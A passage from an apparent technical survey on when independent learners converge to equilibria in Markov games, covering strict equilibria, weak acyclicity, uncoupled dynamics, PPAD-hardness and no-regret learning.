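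These cycles were observed in simulations, so the theorem does not guarantee that learners will cycle in other games with a strict saddle. Learners move away from a strict saddle however small their steps are, so the cycles are not just a result of overly large steps, unlike the outward drift in matching pennies, which vanishes as the steps shrink.

In these games, neither the learners' average policies nor their average payoffs matched the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues found no obvious relationship between the cycles and the equilibria, and they suspect the type of equilibrium is the reason. In matching pennies, the equilibrium neither attracts nor repels policies under gradient flow, and they circle it evenly. A saddle pushes policies away, so the loop they end up on need not be centred on it.

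## Which games without a potential can still be learned?

A potential is enough to make independent learners converge, but it isn't necessary. Learners can also reach an equilibrium if they start close to one of the right kind, or if the game has some other helpful structure. Some of these properties, unlike a potential, survive small changes to the rewards, so they occur in more than a negligible share of games.

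### Near a strict equilibrium

An equilibrium is strict if any agent that deviates from it lowers its own payoff. Each agent then has a single best action in each state, so the equilibrium is deterministic. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that in any finite Markov game where every state gets visited, gradient learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it exactly in finitely many steps.

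In each state, the agent's equilibrium action beats its other actions by some margin. Values change smoothly with the policies, so most of that margin remains when the policies are close to the equilibrium. Each update then shifts probability towards the equilibrium action at a steady speed, until the probability reaches 1 and the projection holds it there. The equilibrium is a corner of the set of policies, and the slope towards it does not fade as the learners get close.

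Let $\Delta$ be the smallest margin over all agents and states, after multiplying each by the discounted number of visits to its state. Measure the distance $D$ between two joint policies by adding up the differences in an agent's action probabilities in one state, and taking the largest such sum. With $n$ agents, $S$ states and $A_i$ actions for agent $i$, the theorem requires a starting distance of at most

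$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,S\sum_i A_i}.$$

Each update with step size $\eta$ then cuts the distance by at least $\eta\Delta/2$, so $2D/(\eta\Delta)$ steps are enough, rounded up.

We can check whether a deterministic joint policy qualifies by solving each agent's decision problem with the other agents' policies fixed, then testing whether every alternative action is strictly worse in every state. A small change to the rewards does not change the result. Finding one that qualifies is harder, because the number of deterministic joint policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and some games, such as the turn-taking game, have no deterministic equilibrium.

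### Cooperation in the two-state prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma whose state signals whether both agents just cooperated has no potential, but it has strict equilibria. In one, both agents always defect. If both agents instead play *Coop*, cooperating after a cooperative signal and defecting otherwise, that is also a strict equilibrium when $\beta=\gamma(1-2e)>\tfrac12$, where $e$ is the probability that the signal is wrong.

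At $\gamma=0.95$ the theorem guarantees very little here. If both start states are equally likely and we rescale the rewards to the theorem's range of 0 to 1, the distance can be at most about 0.0000033. Each agent's probability of cooperating must then start within two millionths of its equilibrium value.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* tested much more distant starting points. Each agent initially cooperated after a cooperative signal with a probability drawn uniformly between 60% and 100%, and always defected after the other signal. The simulation used ten batches of 100 runs for each signal error. The share of runs that ended in the cooperative equilibrium rose as the signal became more reliable, with a standard deviation of three to five percentage points between batches.

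The game is simple enough to calculate what these shares should be. An agent that cooperates alone after the non-cooperative signal loses 1 and cannot improve the next signal, so both keep defecting there. Only the probabilities $p$ and $q$ of cooperating after a cooperative signal change. Under gradient flow, and apart from a positive factor that is the same for both agents,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\beta q^2-1,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2\beta p^2-1.$$

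An agent therefore becomes more cooperative exactly when its partner's probability of cooperating is above $1/\sqrt{2\beta}$. If one agent starts above this threshold and the other below it, they move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which one crosses the threshold first. Solving the equations shows that the agents end up cooperating if $p^2+pq+q^2>3/(2\beta)$ at the start, and defecting if the sum is smaller.

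| Signal error | Threshold for the partner | Simulated runs that ended in cooperation | Share predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 47.8% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 76% | 66.3% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 77.4% | 78% |

The agreement suggests that the remaining runs ended in mutual defection, not in a cycle. Calculations like this are rare. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent proof of local convergence to strict equilibria in repeated games leaves open how large the regions are from which learners reach them.

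### Learning near an equilibrium from noisy play

The theorem in *Gradient play in stochastic games* assumes exact gradients. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that estimate their gradients from play with REINFORCE, a standard method. After each episode, an agent multiplies its total reward by the direction that would have made its own actions more likely. Occasional random actions again limit the noise in the estimates.

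Their rate applies to second-order stationary equilibria. Near one of these, the agents' gradients together point back towards the equilibrium, with a pull that grows at least in proportion to the distance. If the learners start nearby and take steps that shrink as $1/n$ over $n$ episodes, they stay nearby with high probability, and their expected squared distance then falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the distance takes about 16 times as many episodes. The guarantee applies to the current policies, not to an average or the best policy so far.

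At a strict equilibrium, the learners can do much better by changing the projection. Each agent adds up its gradient steps without projecting the total, and plays the valid policy nearest to it. The total drifts far beyond the corner where the equilibrium lies, so a few bad estimates no longer move the policy away. With high probability, the agents reach the exact equilibrium after finitely many episodes, even though their estimates remain noisy.

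If every state gets visited, every second-order stationary equilibrium is strict. Giannou and colleagues found it hard to construct a counterexample but knew of no argument that would rule one out. Suppose an agent has two equally good actions in some state at equilibrium. While the others stay put, it can shift probability from one to the other without changing its value. Its gradient then doesn't push it back toward the equilibrium, but the definition requires that it does. The convergence results for second-order stationary equilibria therefore cover only strict ones. In games where every equilibrium requires randomising, a convergence guarantee needs a different argument.

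### Two learning speeds in zero-sum games

In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's. Anyone with both reward tables can check this by adding them, but independent learners see only their own rewards, so someone else has to tell them the game is zero-sum.

In two-player zero-sum Markov games, gradient learners with equal step sizes can cycle, as in matching pennies. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that giving the agents very different step sizes solves this problem for the slower one. The faster agent stays close to a best reply, so the slower agent in effect improves its payoff against the worst opponent it could face. Gradient domination then ensures that the slower agent doesn't stop at a poor policy.

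In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ again be each agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let the second agent learn 100 times as fast. Under gradient flow, $100x^2+y^2$ stays constant while both agents' probabilities of heads are strictly between 0 and 1. Since $y$ cannot exceed 1, the learners end up on a loop where $x$ stays within 0.1 of zero. The first agent therefore shows heads between 45% and 55% of the time, and no opponent can win more than 0.1 per round from it on average. The second agent may still swing between always showing heads and always showing tails.

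The theorem has the same asymmetry. To bring the slow agent within ε of its best guaranteed payoff, Daskalakis and colleagues use step sizes of order $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow agent and $\varepsilon^{6}$ for the fast one. The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. The payoff guarantee holds on average over the run, so the slow agent's last policy may be worse. Finding a good policy for the fast agent takes a second run with the roles swapped.

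Each agent uses only its own actions and rewards, but the two must agree beforehand which one will learn more slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether agents with the same step size could converge by using a look-ahead step. In their experiments such agents did converge, even on a game that violates the standard condition for proving convergence.

### Some improving path to an equilibrium

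In a game with a potential, every improving deviation raises the potential, so a sequence of them can never cycle. Weak acyclicity is a much weaker condition. It can be defined on a graph whose points are the deterministic joint policies, with an arrow wherever one agent can strictly improve by switching to a best reply. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every point, at least one path of arrows leads to a deterministic equilibrium, even if other paths cycle.

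The boats that keep their own catches satisfy this definition. If one fishes hard and the other lightly, either boat gains by switching to the other's level, and either switch leads to an equilibrium. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) counts all finite Markov potential games as weakly acyclic, so having a potential is only a special case.

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, designed a method for these games in which each agent sees only the state and its own actions and rewards:

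1. All agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase, except that they occasionally try a random action.
2. During the phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each of its actions. The others aren't changing, so the estimates become accurate.
3. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if it is close to a best reply. Otherwise it flips a biased coin and either keeps the policy anyway or switches to a random best reply.

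The coin flip makes a single path sufficient. When several agents want to switch, there is some chance that only the agent on the path switches. With two agents, a fair coin and unique best replies, that chance is at least ¼ per phase. If an equilibrium is never more than three switches away, the agents reach one within any three phases with probability at least 1/64, after which no agent has a reason to switch. The chance that they are still searching after 1,000 phases is then at most about 0.5%, assuming accurate estimates.

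Arslan and Yüksel prove that if the phases are long enough, the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and that they settle there permanently if the phases also lengthen fast enough. The result requires that the agents rarely experiment and that every state be reachable from every other, so an emptied lake would have to restock now and then. The proof also assumes that all agents start their phases together, a condition that the 2023 work on unsynchronised learning relaxes.

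Arslan and Yüksel report that the two-state prisoner's dilemma is weakly acyclic if the agents are patient and the signal is reliable. In their simulation, the agents were at an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 steps, 93% with 100 steps and 99% with 1,000 steps. They give the signal error as 0.3, at which cooperation would not be an equilibrium. But the learners often ended at a different equilibrium from an exact best-reply process run alongside them. This requires at least two equilibria, so the simulation probably used a lower signal error.

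*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes that games where all agents share one objective are always weakly acyclic, but games of common interest, where agents agree on the best outcome, need not be. For example, matching pennies can be given a third action that pays both agents 10 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. The best reply to heads or tails is still heads or tails, so best replies starting from there cycle forever. But an agent that is losing 1 could improve to 0 by choosing the third action, and the other would then follow. A second algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel finds such paths by comparing the current policy with a randomly chosen alternative, which requires learning two sets of values.

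One can test whether a small game is weakly acyclic by computing its whole best-reply graph. With two agents, two actions each and ten states, the graph has about a million points, but with twenty states it has about a trillion, so larger games need a structural argument. If all best replies are unique, a small enough change in rewards leaves every arrow in the graph in place, so weakly acyclic games do not form a set of measure zero. Among random one-shot games with two agents and two actions each, seven in eight are weakly acyclic, while almost none has an exact potential.

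Two recent works extend these methods. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) treats one-shot games where agents' payoff measurements are noisy. Martucci and colleagues remove the requirement that experimentation be rare. Their agents learn the value of the policy they will use, exploration included, and converge to an equilibrium among such exploring policies at any fixed exploration rate, if the phases are long enough.

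These agents also move the values behind their choices only part of the way towards the new estimates. The size of this move doesn't change the set of equilibria, but it does change the probability of reaching each one. In a prisoner's dilemma where agents remember the last round, smaller moves sometimes made cooperation more likely and sometimes defection, depending on how strongly the agents preferred one action to the other while learning.

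### One agent controls the state

The turn-taking game cycles because each agent affects the other's future. In a single-controller game, only one agent's actions affect the transitions, which is easy to check from the transition probabilities. In *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) prove convergence for such games when they also satisfy a condition called equilibrium collapse.

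The condition involves coarse correlated equilibria, which are jointly randomised plans that no agent gains by abandoning in advance. They are weaker than Nash equilibria because the agents' actions may be correlated. A game has equilibrium collapse if the agents reach a Nash equilibrium whenever each independently follows its own part of such a plan.

Two-agent zero-sum games have this property. Under the plan, each agent gets at least what its best reply to the other's part would earn, which is at least its equilibrium payoff. Because the two payoffs sum to zero, neither agent can get more than its equilibrium payoff. Each agent's part of the plan therefore limits the other to its equilibrium payoff. The property also holds in some zero-sum games with many agents, where each agent's reward is a sum over separate two-agent games with its neighbours. There is no simple test for the property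 outside such families.

The learning rule is optimistic gradient ascent, which steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium falls by about 1% per step under this rule, whereas it grows by 1% under plain simultaneous steps.

Games with several states pose another obstacle, because a deviation can change how often the game visits each state. If one agent controls the transitions, the others' deviations don't change the visits. The controller can correct for its own effect by dividing its gradient in each state by the current number of visits. Anagnostides and colleagues show that at least one of the joint policies reached within on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps is then an ε-Nash equilibrium. The controller has to estimate how often the game visits each state, so its learning rule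 differs from the other agents'.

### Separate states with arbitrary rewards

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) assumes instead that each agent has its own state, which depends only on its own actions and which only it sees. The wireless users with separate batteries are an example, but the paper does not require the rewards to have a potential. The agents maximise their average reward per step rather than a discounted sum.

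When each agent has its own separate states, its average reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each of those states, as long as the others' policies are fixed. The game then resembles a one-shot game in which the agents choose these frequencies. They don't know their own transition probabilities, so they estimate them while learning and update after every step.

Etesami proves that, for arbitrary rewards, the policies played over $T$ steps form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium whose error falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The time required depends on the size of each agent's own state space rather than on the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

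The agents' last policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game is variationally stable, meaning that it has a unique equilibrium and the agents' gradients together point towards it from every other joint policy. It is easy to check that agents have separate states, but the stability condition has to hold at every joint policy. Stability also rules out equilibria that need randomising, by the same argument as for second-order stationary equilibria, so only the guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria applies to a version of matching pennies with separate states.

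## What does it cost to reach an equilibrium in the general case?

The convergence guarantees so far all depend on some property of the game, such as a potential, a nearby strict equilibrium or separate states. A learning rule that reached an equilibrium in every general-sum Markov game would have to work without these properties, including in every one-shot game, which is a Markov game with a single state. The first obstacles already appear in one-shot games.

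### Rules that ignore the others' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's update does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. It may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, so an uncoupled learner can know more than an independent learner does. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled rules of the form

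$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=F_i(x;u_i),$$

where $x$ contains all agents' action probabilities and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff function. The functions $F_i$ are smooth and use neither randomness nor memory. Gradient flow has this form. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. (By convergence they mean that small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially.) Without the restriction on information, the problem would be trivial, because the agents could compute the equilibrium from everyone's payoffs and move straight towards it.

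The proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three agents each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Agent $i$ gets $a_i$ if it shows heads and the next agent shows tails, 1 if it shows tails and the next agent shows heads, and 0 if they match. In Jordan's version every $a_i$ is 1, and in the only equilibrium each agent shows heads half the time.

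Now raise $a_3$ from 1 to about 1.04. The third agent is then indifferent when the first shows heads 51% of the time, so the equilibrium moves to 51% for the first agent and stays at 50% for the others. A convergent rule has to be at rest there. But the first agent's own payoffs haven't changed, and an uncoupled rule ignores the third agent's payoffs. The first agent must therefore also stand still at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%, although this is not an equilibrium of that game. The same argument works for every probability close to 50%, so at the original equilibrium

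$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_1}=0,$$

and likewise for the other two agents.

The sum of these three derivatives is the rate at which a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium gains or loses volume. The sum is zero, so the cloud keeps its volume and its points cannot all converge to the equilibrium. When gradient learners play this game, a small deviation from the equilibrium shrinks at rate 2 in one direction and grows at rate 1 in two others, so the learners spiral away.

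The proof uses only games whose payoffs are arbitrarily close to Jordan's, so the result does not depend on an exotic range of games. It also does not assume that agents try to improve their payoffs. Earlier results, starting with Shapley's, covered rules under which agents roughly try to do so. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the obstacle is the lack of information about the others' payoffs.

Some uncoupled rules converge in particular families of games, such as two-agent zero-sum games and two-agent potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that knowing the family already gives an agent information about the other's payoffs. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in any game. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal coordinates the agents' actions, and no agent gains by deviating after learning which action the signal assigns to it. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half-seriously,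 a conservation law under which coordination must come from either the equilibrium or the learning rule.

### Rules that know every payoff

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues drop the restriction on information in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023). Their agents may know every payoff and have unlimited computing power. The learning rule only has to move the joint policy continuously and deterministically, and leave it unchanged at every Nash equilibrium.

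They call such a rule Nash-convergent if there is a continuous function $V$ of the joint policy that falls whenever the agents are not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. In a potential game, the potential with its sign reversed does this for gradient flow. But $V$ need not match any agent's gains, so it is a much weaker requirement than a potential. Milionis and colleagues prove that some games have no Nash-convergent rule, whether time is continuous or moves in steps. Their example has two agents with three actions each:

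| First agent's action | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pairs of actions are equilibria: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). From each pair to the next, one agent switches to an equally good action, and every mixture of the two actions is also an equilibrium. The last pair connects back to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

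The proof uses a branch of topology called Conley index theory, but the idea is simple. Suppose a Nash-convergent rule exists. After enough time, it moves every joint policy into a thin tube around the loop. The set of all joint policies has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a point within it. If we apply the rule to every stage of this shrinking for long enough, the loop stays where it is, because the rule doesn't move equilibria, and all the later stages end up inside the tube. The loop would then shrink to a point inside the tube, which is impossible, just as a string that runs all the way round inside a bicycle tyre cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tyre.

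The theorem allows some rules to take every starting point in this game to an equilibrium, and Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that such rules exist. But these rules have no function $V$, so arbitrarily small errors can carry the agents away from an equilibrium and eventually back to it.

The example is also degenerate, which means that numerical coincidences give some policies more best replies than usual. Almost no game is degenerate, and every nondegenerate game has a Nash-convergent rule. The rule moves the agents' policies straight toward one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total that the agents could gain by switching to their best replies. The function $V$ is then the squared distance to that equilibrium.

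Milionis and colleagues extend their theorem to a positive-measure set of games around the example. For these games, no rule converges to the set of ε-Nash equilibria when ε is small enough. This version assumes that the rule leaves the agents in place at every ε-Nash equilibrium, even though an agent there may still be able to gain up to ε by moving.

### Searching at random

Neither theorem covers rules that use randomness. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) proposes such a rule for one-shot games that the agents play repeatedly. Each agent keeps a randomised policy for a long stretch of play and occasionally tries other actions. If another action would have done noticeably better, the agent draws a completely new policy at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

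An agent needs only its own payoffs to learn equilibrium play, and doesn't even have to know that it has an opponent. Foster and Young prove that, under their learning rule, play comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium behaviour in any finite game with two agents. Germano and Lugosi modify the rule so that the agents' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in general finite games.

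Similar rules exist for Markov games with several states. The best-reply methods of Arslan and Yüksel can get stuck in games where best replies cycle. Along a satisficing path, an agent keeps its policy if that policy is within ε of a best reply, and otherwise may switch to any policy. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) uses such paths to extend the idea of weak acyclicity.

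*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that in a two-agent Markov game, a satisficing path leads from any pair of policies to an ε-Nash equilibrium in at most two steps. If both agents are dissatisfied, both can switch straight to an equilibrium. If only one is, there is a point between its current policy and a best reply where it first becomes satisfied. If the other agent is still satisfied at that point, the two are at an ε-Nash equilibrium. If not, the first agent can stop slightly earlier, where both are dissatisfied, and then both can switch to an equilibrium. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) proves that satisficing paths to equilibrium exist in every finite one-shot game, with any number of agents.

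These results guarantee that a path exists, but agents that don't know where the equilibrium is have to find it by chance. Suppose two agents each have two actions in each of ten states, and the only equilibrium requires both to randomise in every state. A random draw has a one-in-ten chance of landing within five percentage points of any one of the 20 equilibrium probabilities, so its chance of landing that close to all of them is 1 in $10^{20}$. At a billion draws per second, this would take about 3,000 years on average, even if the agents could test each draw instantly. Milionis and colleagues similarly note that jumping to random policies eventually finds a good approximation to an equilibrium but takes exponential time.

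### How hard is an equilibrium to compute?

Random search is slow partly because it uses so little information, but knowing the whole game may not help much. To go directly to an equilibrium, agents must first compute one. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of that computation using a class of problems called PPAD.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated efficiently into the following one. A short program takes any point in a huge set, such as the set of all strings of 300 binary digits, and gives its predecessor and successor, if it has them. No point has more than one of each. One known point has a successor but no predecessor. The path that starts there must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end other than the known one. Following the path always works, but may take more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

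A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, where "fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, unlike the better-known NP-hard problems, which often ask whether a solution exists.

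Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games with two agents, and even if a good approximation is enough. This also limits learning, because anyone who knows a game can simulate learners playing it. If a learning rule with polynomial-time updates always reached a good approximate equilibrium after polynomially many steps, simulating it would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. This argument doesn't exclude rules that converge more slowly.

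Biggar and colleagues ask whether even the individual updates must be hard to compute. They conjecture that if every nondegenerate game had a rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium and whose updates can be computed efficiently, all problems in PPAD would have fast algorithms. They prove this for rules that move straight toward one equilibrium. Under such a rule, the direction of movement from any starting point defines a line that contains the equilibrium, and the paper shows how to quickly find an equilibrium on a given line.

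They also consider rules for which an agent can efficiently compute both the update and the function $V$. If such a rule existed for every nondegenerate game, PPAD would equal CLS, a class within PPAD whose problems come with an efficiently computable quantity that falls at every step along the path. Researchers don't expect the two classes to be equal, so in general there is probably no easily computed substitute for a potential that measures the agents' progress towards equilibrium.

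The general conjecture remains open. The usual kind of proof queries the rule at various points and tries to build an equilibrium from its outputs. Biggar and colleagues show that this approach is unlikely to settle the conjecture, because a rule can converge even when its outputs contain no useful information.

### What the state adds

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute in a one-shot game. With two agents and ten actions each, a joint plan consists of 100 probabilities $p(a,b)$. The first agent cannot gain by abandoning it for a fixed action $x$ if

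$$\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\big[r_1(x,b)-r_1(a,b)\big]\le 0.$$

This condition is linear in the unknown probabilities, and the two agents have only 20 such conditions in total, so a standard linear program solves the problem. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same conditions, but it also requires each $p(a,b)$ to be the product of two separate probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

The advantage disappears in discounted Markov games if the plan has to be stationary, meaning it gives the same joint probabilities whenever the game is in a given state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two agents who take turns, a discount factor of ½ and an allowed error that doesn't shrink as the game grows.

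The proof uses turn-based games because only one agent's action matters in each state. The agents have no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so a joint plan can do no more than independent randomisation, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. It remains to explain why a Nash equilibrium is hard to find when no two agents act at once.

The turn-taking game of Zinkevich and colleagues illustrates the answer. The first agent does best by doing the opposite of the second, and the second does best by copying the first. If "send" is 1 and "keep" is 0, the first agent acts as a NOT gate in a circuit, and the second acts as a wire that feeds the gate's output back into its input. No assignment of 0 and 1 satisfies both, so the equilibrium has to use probabilities in between.

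Daskalakis and colleagues use small groups of states as gates and combine them into larger circuits. In each state, the probability that the agent in control chooses action 1 represents a value in the circuit, and the rewards and transitions make that agent's best reply depend on the values at the gate's inputs. An equilibrium then gives values that approximately satisfy every gate, and finding such values is known to be PPAD-hard for circuits with feedback. A one-shot game has no later states, so it can link one agent's choice to another's like this only if they act at the same time.

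This hardness result applies to plans that are an equilibrium from every start state. If the plan only has to be an equilibrium on average over the start states, the proof requires the allowed error to be inversely proportional to the number of states. For a fixed error, the proof relies on an unproven conjecture about PPAD.

Dropping stationarity makes the problem easy again. If the plan may depend on the time step, one can compute it backwards. The last step is a one-shot game, which a linear program can solve. Its solution gives the value of reaching each state, which turns the previous step into another one-shot game, and so on. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first 46 steps account for more than 99% of the total weight of all rewards, so a plan for those steps followed by arbitrary behaviour is close to an equilibrium. A stationary plan is harder to compute because the same probabilities must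 fit both the current incentives and the future values that create them. Extending the backward calculation doesn't necessarily help, since the plan may never settle, as when value iteration cycles.

| Target | One-shot game | Markov game, stationary | Markov game, time-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | easy | PPAD-hard | easy |

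### Hard even when one agent controls the state

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues relies on both agents controlling transitions, each in its own states. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard when one agent controls all the transitions and both influence rewards. This holds even for two agents with two actions each, for any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16.

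By contrast, the optimistic gradient method of Anagnostides and colleagues reaches a Nash equilibrium in single-controller games with equilibrium collapse. The hard games cannot have equilibrium collapse, because the method would otherwise solve them efficiently. Farina and colleagues give an example in which collapse fails. In one state, the second agent wants to match the first. The plan has both agents choose action 0 with probability 4/5 and both choose action 1 with probability 1/5, so they always match. If the second agent ignored the plan and always chose action 0, it would match only 80% of the time. But if both agents randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time, so the second agent would gain by always choosing 0.

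Single-controller games have an efficient, slightly more complex alternative. A shared random number, drawn once at the start, selects a stationary policy for each agent to use throughout. Independent learning rules can find an equilibrium among such plans. The initial draw correlates what agents do in different states, so the resulting plan isn't a fixed joint rule for each state.

### Learning without regret

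An agent has no regret if, averaged over many episodes, it does at least as well as the best single policy would have done if the others had behaved the same way. This is weaker than having no Nash regret, which compares the agent with a best reply that can change at each learning step.

In one-shot games, simple independent rules achieve no regret whatever the other agents do. One such rule, Hedge, increases the probability of each action exponentially with its past payoffs. Its total regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, so its average regret falls to zero. If every agent uses a no-regret rule, then picking one past round at random and having every agent play its policy from that round gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

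In a Markov game, one could treat every policy as an action and use the same rules, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, ask whether something more efficient could work if all agents used the same algorithm independently. Their games have episodes with a fixed number of steps, and the policies that define regret may depend on everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. They prove three negative results:

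| Agents | What they know | What cannot exist | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the whole game | a polynomial-time algorithm with no regret, if policies depend only on the state and step | PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| 3 | the whole game | a polynomial-time algorithm with no regret, even if policies use memory | the same, including randomised algorithms |
| $m$ | only what they observe in play | an algorithm with no regret that uses fewer than exponentially many episodes in $m$ | none |

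The first two results are about computing time, while the third is about data and holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. The third does not rule out learning with a small, fixed number of agents, because they can estimate the whole game from a polynomial number of episodes and then compute good policies, however long that takes.

The results also apply to a central program that chooses everyone's policies, provided that the agents randomise independently within each episode, so lack of communication between the agents isn't the cause.

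The proof works because the list of past policies is short enough that an agent can learn to predict the others within an episode. Suppose the agents have used a million joint policies, and a plan picks one of them at random for a new episode. In the constructed game, the agents essentially play the same one-shot game many times in each episode. An agent that deviates from the plan can watch the others' actions, work out which policies on the list fit them, and respond to the actions it predicts. Since 20 yes-or-no answers distinguish a million possibilities, it soon predicts the others well. If even this agent cannot gain, the agents' independent choices must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in some step. A fast no-regret algorithm would therefore find Nash equilibria quickly, which is PPAD-hard.

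The result depends on allowing deviations that use memory. Foster and colleagues point out that an efficient independent algorithm exists if agents compare themselves only with policies that ignore the history of the episode. That standard is weak because an agent with memory can do better against opponents that vary their policies between episodes. According to Farina and colleagues, it is still an open question whether agents with stationary policies can efficiently avoid regret relative to other stationary policies in discounted games.

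### What agents can learn efficiently

Agents can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium from a polynomial number of episodes if their plan may depend on time and they share a source of random numbers. V-learning, a family of methods from 2021, has each agent run a no-regret rule in every state. The number of episodes depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, not on the number of joint actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the largest number of actions is 5, and there are about 9.8 million joint actions. The resulting plan depends on the history of play, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes.

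Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR, an algorithm whose plan depends only on the state and the time step. It works backwards from the last step, as when solving a known game, but the agents solve each one-shot problem by learning from play. It also stores policies that reach rarely visited states, so that the agents can return to those states. Each agent records only its own actions. To carry out the plan afterwards, the agents use a shared random number to choose one of their past visits to the current state at the current step, and each repeats the action it took then.

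For discounted games with $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per agent, the number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{S^3A}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\varepsilon^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is polynomial but can be enormous, since $(1-\gamma)^{-10}$ is already ten billion at $\gamma=0.9$. Later work cited by Farina and colleagues improved the dependence on the error from $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

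This efficiency comes with a less stable outcome than in a Markov potential game, where the agents' own policies approach a stationary equilibrium. In the general case, the agents have to stop learning and carry out a plan that requires a common clock and a shared random signal. The policies they use while learning generally don't form an equilibrium. If PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm, the independent phase of V-learning cannot even guarantee every agent low regret.

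The guarantee also holds only on average over the start states, so an agent may gain by deviating if play reaches a state that is very unlikely under the plan. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that no learning algorithm can avoid this, because agents get no data from states they cannot reach often enough.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also have agents act against their own interests. Suppose two people each go to a café or a library and get 1 if they meet. Each can also pay a pointless fee of 0.4. Under the plan, a shared coin picks the place, and both go there and pay the fee, so each ends up with 0.6. Someone who abandons the plan in advance has to choose a place without seeing the coin, so they meet the other person half the time and get 0.5 on average. The plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although each person would be better off going to the chosen place without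 paying.

A correlated equilibrium rules out the fee, because no agent can gain by deviating after learning its assigned action. Farina and colleagues report that agents can also learn time-dependent correlated equilibria at the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. Stationary correlated equilibria are still PPAD-hard to find, because each one is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, and those are PPAD-hard to find.

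## How can the distance from a potential game be measured?

Almost no general-sum game has an exact potential, but some come close, such as the game of the two boats that pool 99% of their catch. A measure of a game's distance from a potential game would show how much of the theory of potential games still applies to it. The first such measures were for one-shot games.

### Splitting a one-shot game into parts

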